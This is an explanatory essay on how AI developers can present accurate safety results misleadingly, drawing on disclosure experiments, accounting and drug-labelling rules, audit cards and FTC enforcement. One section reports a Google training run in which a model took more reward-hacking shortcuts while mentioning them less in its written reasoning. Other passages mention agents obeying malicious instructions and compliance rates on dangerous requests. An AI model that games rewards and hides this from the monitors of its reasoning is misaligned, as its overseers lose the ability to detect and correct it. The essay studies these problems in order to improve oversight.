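Merck had an obvious interest in the explanation that cleared its drug, and a developer reporting on the safety of its own product is in a similar position. It wants customers to buy the product and regulators not to intervene, so it has a reason to pick the most favourable accurate presentation. With enough results to choose from, it can nearly always find a favourable one. If two rival developers have equally safe agents, and chance alone decides which agent does better on each of ten tests, the first developer has a 99.9% chance of winning at least one test (1 − 0.5^10) and will win five on average. If it publishes only its wins, its agent will look safer than its rival's on every published test.

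### Why silence should give bad results away

Economists showed between 1978 and 1981 that this kind of selection should fail if readers consider why a developer might not publish. Suppose five developers have agents that fail in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of tasks, and readers know these five rates but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, readers will assume the average of 3% for every agent, so the developer at 1% gains by publishing. The other four average 3.5%, so the developer at 2% publishes too. The remaining three average 4%, so the developer at 3% publishes, and the last two average 4.5%, so the developer at 4% does as well. Only the developer at 5% is left, and readers can infer its rate without a published figure.

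This result, known as unraveling, is convenient for governments. According to *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), it implies that companies will disclose everything voluntarily as long as publishing is cheap and readers can verify the figures. But many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until the law required it, and many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well.

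Companies can have other reasons for not reporting a result. A developer may never have run the test, and some sellers may avoid testing so that nobody can ask for the result. Others may fear lawsuits or having to explain a worse number next year. A reader who always assumed the worst would be unfair to some of these companies. Jin and colleagues needed a setting without these complications to find out whether readers are sceptical enough.

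### The secret-number experiment

In an experiment at Harvard Business School, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played a game. In each of 45 rounds, a "sender" saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and had to either report it truthfully or stay silent. A "receiver" then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high, much as a developer benefits when customers think well of its product.

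According to the theory, senders should report everything except a 1, and receivers should treat a missing report as a 1. Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time, but they reported only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. In the sessions without feedback, receivers who saw no report guessed about 2.25 on average, so a sender with a 2 did better by not reporting it.

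When receivers learned the true number after every round, their average guess about an unreported number fell to 1.9. Senders no longer gained by hiding a 2, and they reported 2s more often. Learning was much slower when Jin and colleagues gave only summary statistics for the whole group, and people who had no feedback and always played the same role did not improve significantly. Multiplying the payoffs by ten for one further decision did not eliminate the mistakes either.

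The result also held with a wider range of numbers, from 1 to 10. In sessions with 84 other people, the numbers that senders hid averaged 2.6, but receivers guessed 3.4 on average. Even in groups that switched roles, people hid low numbers as senders and overestimated hidden numbers as receivers.

Customers of AI developers get much less feedback than the players did. A hospital that buys an agent without a published deletion rate may never learn the rate, and it may buy such software only once every few years. Regulators are better placed, since they can demand the withheld numbers and see how often they were bad. The experiment involved small sums and abstract numbers, so it can't show how sceptical an experienced official would be. But it does show that people can be too trusting even when everyone knows that the sender has the number and chose to withhold it.

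### Truthful reports that are hard to read

A law can require companies to publish a result but let them choose the form, as California's SB 53 does. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) tested this kind of rule in *Complex Disclosure*, using an experiment in which 294 people played 30 rounds. In each round, a sender had a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully to a receiver, but could choose how complicated to make the report. A sender with a 3 could show a plain 3, or have the computer produce up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to 3. The receiver had 60 seconds to work out the secret number.

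Unraveling should occur here too, because a sender with a good number has reason to show it plainly. But senders chose simple reports, with five numbers or fewer, less than half the time. Most senders with a secret number of 9 or 10 showed a single number, while most with a 1 or 2 showed the maximum of 20. This helped the senders with low numbers, because receivers overestimated a secret 1 by about 1.2 on average and a secret 2 by about 0.9.

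Unlike with silence, feedback after every round did not solve the problem, apparently because receivers understood the tactic in general but failed to apply it to the report in front of them. After the game, Jin and colleagues asked players what the average secret number had been when a report contained 16 to 20 numbers. The players' average answer was 2.5, which was more pessimistic than the true average of 3.6. Yet during the game, they had guessed an average of 4.2 for those reports.

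Overconfidence could explain the difference. Somebody who hurriedly adds up 20 numbers and gets 7 should doubt the sum, because senders rarely reported a 7 in such a complicated way. About a third of the players overestimated their score on a short arithmetic test, and they also tended to guess too high in the game. Only 13% naively believed that the numbers in complicated reports were better than they really were. The link with overconfidence is a correlation, but it suggests that a warning such as "companies bury bad news" may not help readers who already believe it and trust their own reading too much.

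Adding numbers under time pressure is only a rough approximation of reading a system card. A card may also be long because the model went through many tests, and specialists need the detail. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that those required to publish information can still benefit from choosing how to present it.

Companies can disclose vaguely instead of disclosing precisely or staying silent. In an experiment reported in *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) found that senders profited from vague messages by fooling less sophisticated receivers. Requiring precise messages made them easier to interpret, but fewer types of sender disclosed anything. A rule that bans phrases such as "very rare" could therefore lead some developers to omit the topic, unless the rule also requires them to cover it.

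### The shortcuts in a Google training run

Developers can also mislead readers without hiding anything, by reporting one of several measures that moved in different directions. Google published such a case in October 2026. Developers read a model's written reasoning to check for "reward hacking", which means getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

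| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model took more shortcuts and discussed them less, but a reader who saw only the first row would think it had largely stopped taking them. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that the number of hacks grew in proportion to their signs. For every 1,000 hacks at the start, of which 112 went unmentioned, there would be 1,260 by the end, of which 36.4%, or about 459, went unmentioned. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell only from 888 to 801. Much of the 61% fall would then reflect fewer words about each hack.

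The rise to 36.4% would also mislead on its own, because a share can rise while its numerator stays the same. If silent hacks had stayed at 112 while open ones fell from 888 to 196, the silent share would also have been 36.4%, even though the model would have taken 69% fewer shortcuts. Readers can rule this out only because Google also published the 26% increase.

Google deserves credit for publishing all of these figures, since outsiders could not have discovered them. It also compared the run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first. The first run was small and not part of any model Google released, so its numbers don't measure how Gemini 4 Argon behaves.

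### Results before and after safeguards

Many AI products consist of a model and a set of safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests and filters that block dangerous answers. A failure rate measured with the safeguards on depends on both. Suppose two products each give dangerous help with 1% of harmful requests. In the first, the model alone would help with every request, and the safeguards stop 99% of them. In the second, the model alone would help with 2%, and the safeguards stop half of those. The products have the same measured failure rate, but if somebody finds a way around the safeguards, the first will help with every harmful request and the second with only 2%.

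*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report test results both before and after safeguards are applied. It found that companies rarely did this. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. For Claude 3.5, Anthropic reported only tests with refusals reduced. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only tests with safeguards on, and DeepSeek reported nothing for R1.

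Two tests of four then-current models illustrated the point. The first measured knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, using questions harmless enough to pass the safety filters. The second turned those questions into realistic dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
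| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

An official who saw only the chemistry scores would treat o1 and GPT-4o alike, and one who saw only the compliance rates would treat o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro alike. An official who saw both would learn that GPT-4o is knowledgeable and poorly guarded, while o1 depends heavily on its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so the chemistry scores are only an approximation. They present the exercise as a demonstration, not a safety assessment.

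*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper on the same proposal, recommends that companies give the full results to approved government bodies and meet a minimum standard in public. This partly addresses a concern developers could raise, that attackers could learn from published pre-mitigation results which models are worth breaking into. The division also suits the two audiences, since a customer mainly needs to know how the finished product behaves, while an official deciding how strictly to guard a model has to know what would happen if the safeguards failed.

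By October 2026, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon included both an assessment of the model's potential for misuse, which begins on page 21, and a chapter on the safeguards against misuse, which begins on page 55. Readers have to combine the two themselves, and no experiment has tested whether they would judge a model differently if the results appeared side by side.

### Equal prominence in company accounts

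Listed companies in the US must report profit according to standard accounting principles, but many also publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out costs they consider unusual. Since 2003, US securities law has required a company that includes an adjusted figure in a filing to give the comparable standard figure "equal or greater prominence" and show how to get from one to the other. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have said that a company breaks this rule if, for example, it puts the adjusted figure first, prints it in larger type, or calls it a record without describing the standard figure just as prominently.

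The SEC enforced this rule in 2018, when the home-security company ADT paid a $100,000 penalty over earnings announcements that gave adjusted figures more prominence than standard ones. The penalty was trivial for a company with annual revenue above $4 billion, but few companies want to explain such an order to investors.

An experiment by the accounting researcher Brooke Elliott, published in 2006, supports both parts of the rule. Emphasis on the adjusted figure influenced non-professional investors' judgements, and a table reconciling the two figures reduced that influence. The investment decisions in the experiment were hypothetical.

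A similar rule for AI could let a developer advertise a "not unsafe" score of 98% only if it printed the 2% violation rate as prominently. But AI has no standard failure rate comparable to the standard profit figure in accounting. Before a regulator can require developers to give such a rate equal prominence, somebody has to define the test, the denominator and the conditions.

### Absolute numbers and the drug facts box

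In guidance completed in June 2023, the FDA recommends that companies advertising prescription drugs to consumers state benefits and risks as absolute frequencies, such as 20 out of 100, or as percentages. A company that gives a relative figure should also give the absolute one. The FDA also recommends including the control group's result and drawing charts in proportion to the numbers.

If NIST had followed this advice, it would have given both rates when it announced that DeepSeek agents were "12 times more likely" to obey malicious instructions. But the guidance is not binding, and the research behind it is mostly about what consumers remember and understand, so it is weaker evidence about what they would choose.

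In *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested how a drug facts box affects people's choices. The box is a one-page table, loosely modelled on the nutrition label on food, that gives the percentage of people who had each good and bad outcome with and without the drug. In two randomised trials, American adults read real drug advertisements. For one group, the researchers replaced the small print that normally accompanies them with the box.

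The first trial had 231 participants and compared two heartburn drugs, one much more effective than the other.

| Response | With the box | With the usual small print |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one drug was a lot more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Knew that the side effects were similar | 80% | 38% |
| Would choose the better drug if both were free | 68% | 31% |

The second trial had 219 participants and measured only understanding. It included a statin, a drug that lowers the risk of heart attacks. With the box, 72% of participants correctly stated how much the statin reduced the risk, compared with 9% of those with the small print. Most of the small-print group overestimated the benefit, 65% by a factor of ten or more.

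These effects are large, and choosing between heartburn drugs is closer to a purchasing decision than what most studies of wording tested. But the choice was hypothetical, and the usual small print is so poor that almost any clear table might have done better. The trials also changed several things at once, including layout and the amount of numerical information, so they can't show which feature mattered most.

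The format would suit AI agents well, since "with the drug" and "without it" could become "with safeguards" and "without them". In the closest test on AI documents, Bogucka and colleagues tested their one-page card but did not report which recommendations readers made.

### Showing both sides of a percentage

The easiest remedy is double framing, in which a developer reports both rates, as in "97% passed and 3% failed." Readers then see both sides and cannot infer anything from the developer's choice of wording. Leong and colleagues used this form as the neutral wording in their first basketball experiment.

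Katrina Armstrong and colleagues (2002) asked 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia to consider a hypothetical preventive operation, showing each person a graph of survival over time, a graph of deaths over time, or both. People who saw only the deaths graph were less likely to want the operation and answered questions about the data less accurately than either of the other groups. Adding the survival graph therefore removed a disadvantage of showing deaths alone, but it did not necessarily produce responses midway between those of the two single-graph groups.

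The order of the numbers can also matter, as it did in the Norwegian trial of blood-pressure medication. A regulator that requires both numbers would have to decide which comes first and apply the same order to every company.

### Statistical training

An alternative to changing the document is to train its readers. In *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, Borracci, Arribalzaga and Thierer (2020) gave medical students and residents in Argentina a questionnaire on simulated medical decisions before and after a course on probability, sampling and effect size. The course lasted a semester for the students and two months for the residents. Complete answers came from 79 students and 93 residents.

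The students became less likely to overlook the size of a sample, and their answers depended less on whether a problem was framed in terms of gains or losses. The residents' responses depended less on whether a message described the benefits of acting or the drawbacks of not acting.

The course did less to reduce the framing effects most relevant to failure rates. The effect of attribute framing shrank only partly among the students, and among the residents the estimated effect was slightly larger after the course. The most persistent effect in both groups was diminishing sensitivity, the tendency to see a change from 1 to 2 as larger than a change from 101 to 102. The salience model depends on this tendency.

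The study had no untrained comparison group, and everyone answered the same questions twice, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Borracci and colleagues collected the answers anonymously and could not track individuals. Even if the course produced all of the improvement, an agency would have little reason to rely on training alone. This conclusion fits the large framing effects among accountants.

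### Audit cards and Evaluation Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every AI evaluation report should put its results in context by stating who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Report authors should also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

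Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on AI models from 2023 to 2025 against this list, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the auditors had tested (1.25). They did worst on access (0.35) and on how the auditors were selected and paid (0.15), the items a reader would need to judge whether the auditors were independent. Scores also varied widely within the same company, with four Google DeepMind documents scoring between 0.56 and 1.44.

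The scores measure how complete a report is, not how good the evaluation was. A report that admits it had no outside review, and justifies this, gets full marks for that item. This sensibly rewards candour, but a customer could mistake a high score for a good audit.

Evaluation Cards, an online catalogue of published results for thousands of models, separates scores that developers produced from those produced by independent testers. It also warns users when two scores come from different setups and shouldn't be compared. Only about 3% of the scores in the catalogue have complete documentation of how the test was run. When a developer has published nothing on a topic, the catalogue displays "not reported" instead of leaving the topic out.

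Making gaps visible addresses readers' failure to think about missing information, but the secret-number experiment suggests that the results will be modest. Receivers in that game saw an empty space and knew that the sender had chosen to leave it empty, yet they still guessed too high. A catalogue might do better if it also reported what such gaps have usually hidden, although the players were slow to learn from summary statistics of that kind. The published accounts of audit cards and Evaluation Cards include no trial with readers, so the cards' effect on comprehension and decisions is unknown.

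### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Authorities can also act after a company has misled people. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement can be deceptive because of what it omits, and the FTC considers the overall impression it gives a reasonable consumer. A company could therefore break the law by presenting an accurate number in a misleading way, even if no rule specifies the format.

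In 2026 the commission began to examine AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the subpoenas, which were part of an investigation, begun in the summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the commission had sent the demands, each more than 50 pages long, on 14 October. It requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. According to Curi's source, the commission also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

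The request for marketing materials suggests that the commission is interested in what the companies told customers, but it has not accused either company of misstating a safety metric. On the day the commission sent the demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. If these cases reach judgment, they could provide the first official view on whether a phrase such as "extremely rare" can deceive when the underlying percentage is correct.

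Enforcement of this kind is flexible enough that a company can't escape it by following the letter of a template, but it is slow. The FDA issued its warning about Vioxx only after Merck had promoted the drug to doctors for months. By the time a court decides whether the launch announcement for an AI agent was misleading, many customers will have bought the agent, and its developer may have replaced it.

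### Gaming a fixed format

One weakness of fixed formats is that companies learn to do well on whatever the format measures. *Complex Disclosure*, by Jin and colleagues, cites several studies of this problem. Lu (2012) found that nursing homes improved on the measures in public report cards and got worse on others. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that when two US states published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals responded partly by avoiding sicker patients.

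An AI developer could improve its reported failure rate without turning anyone away. If a standard form required failures per action, the developer could redesign its agent to take ten small actions instead of one large one. An agent that failed in 1% of tasks would still do so, but its reported rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. Google's training run showed that pressure on one visible measure can improve that measure while the underlying behaviour gets worse.

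A fixed format can also hide a failure it has no row for. No standard table of crash rates in 2023 would have had a row for dragging a pedestrian while pulling over. And if every card has the same 20 numbers, readers may assume that those numbers cover everything important.

Supporters of standard formats can reply that free formats are even easier to game. A developer that chooses its own denominator can change it with each release. If the denominator is standard, critics can see how developers exploit it, and regulators can fix it for everyone at once. A required box also doesn't have to replace the rest of the document. The SEC lets companies publish adjusted profits as long as they also give the standard figure, and the EU's Code of Practice gives officials the full results and random samples of what the model did.

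Regulators could make gaming harder by standardizing the wording and layout but not the test questions. If an independent body chose new tasks for each round, developers could not prepare for particular ones, and CAISI's experience with hijacking attacks shows how much difference new material can make. However, this year's failure rate would no longer be comparable with last year's unless the body also ran the older models on the new tasks. That would require developers to keep those models available for testing after withdrawing them from sale.
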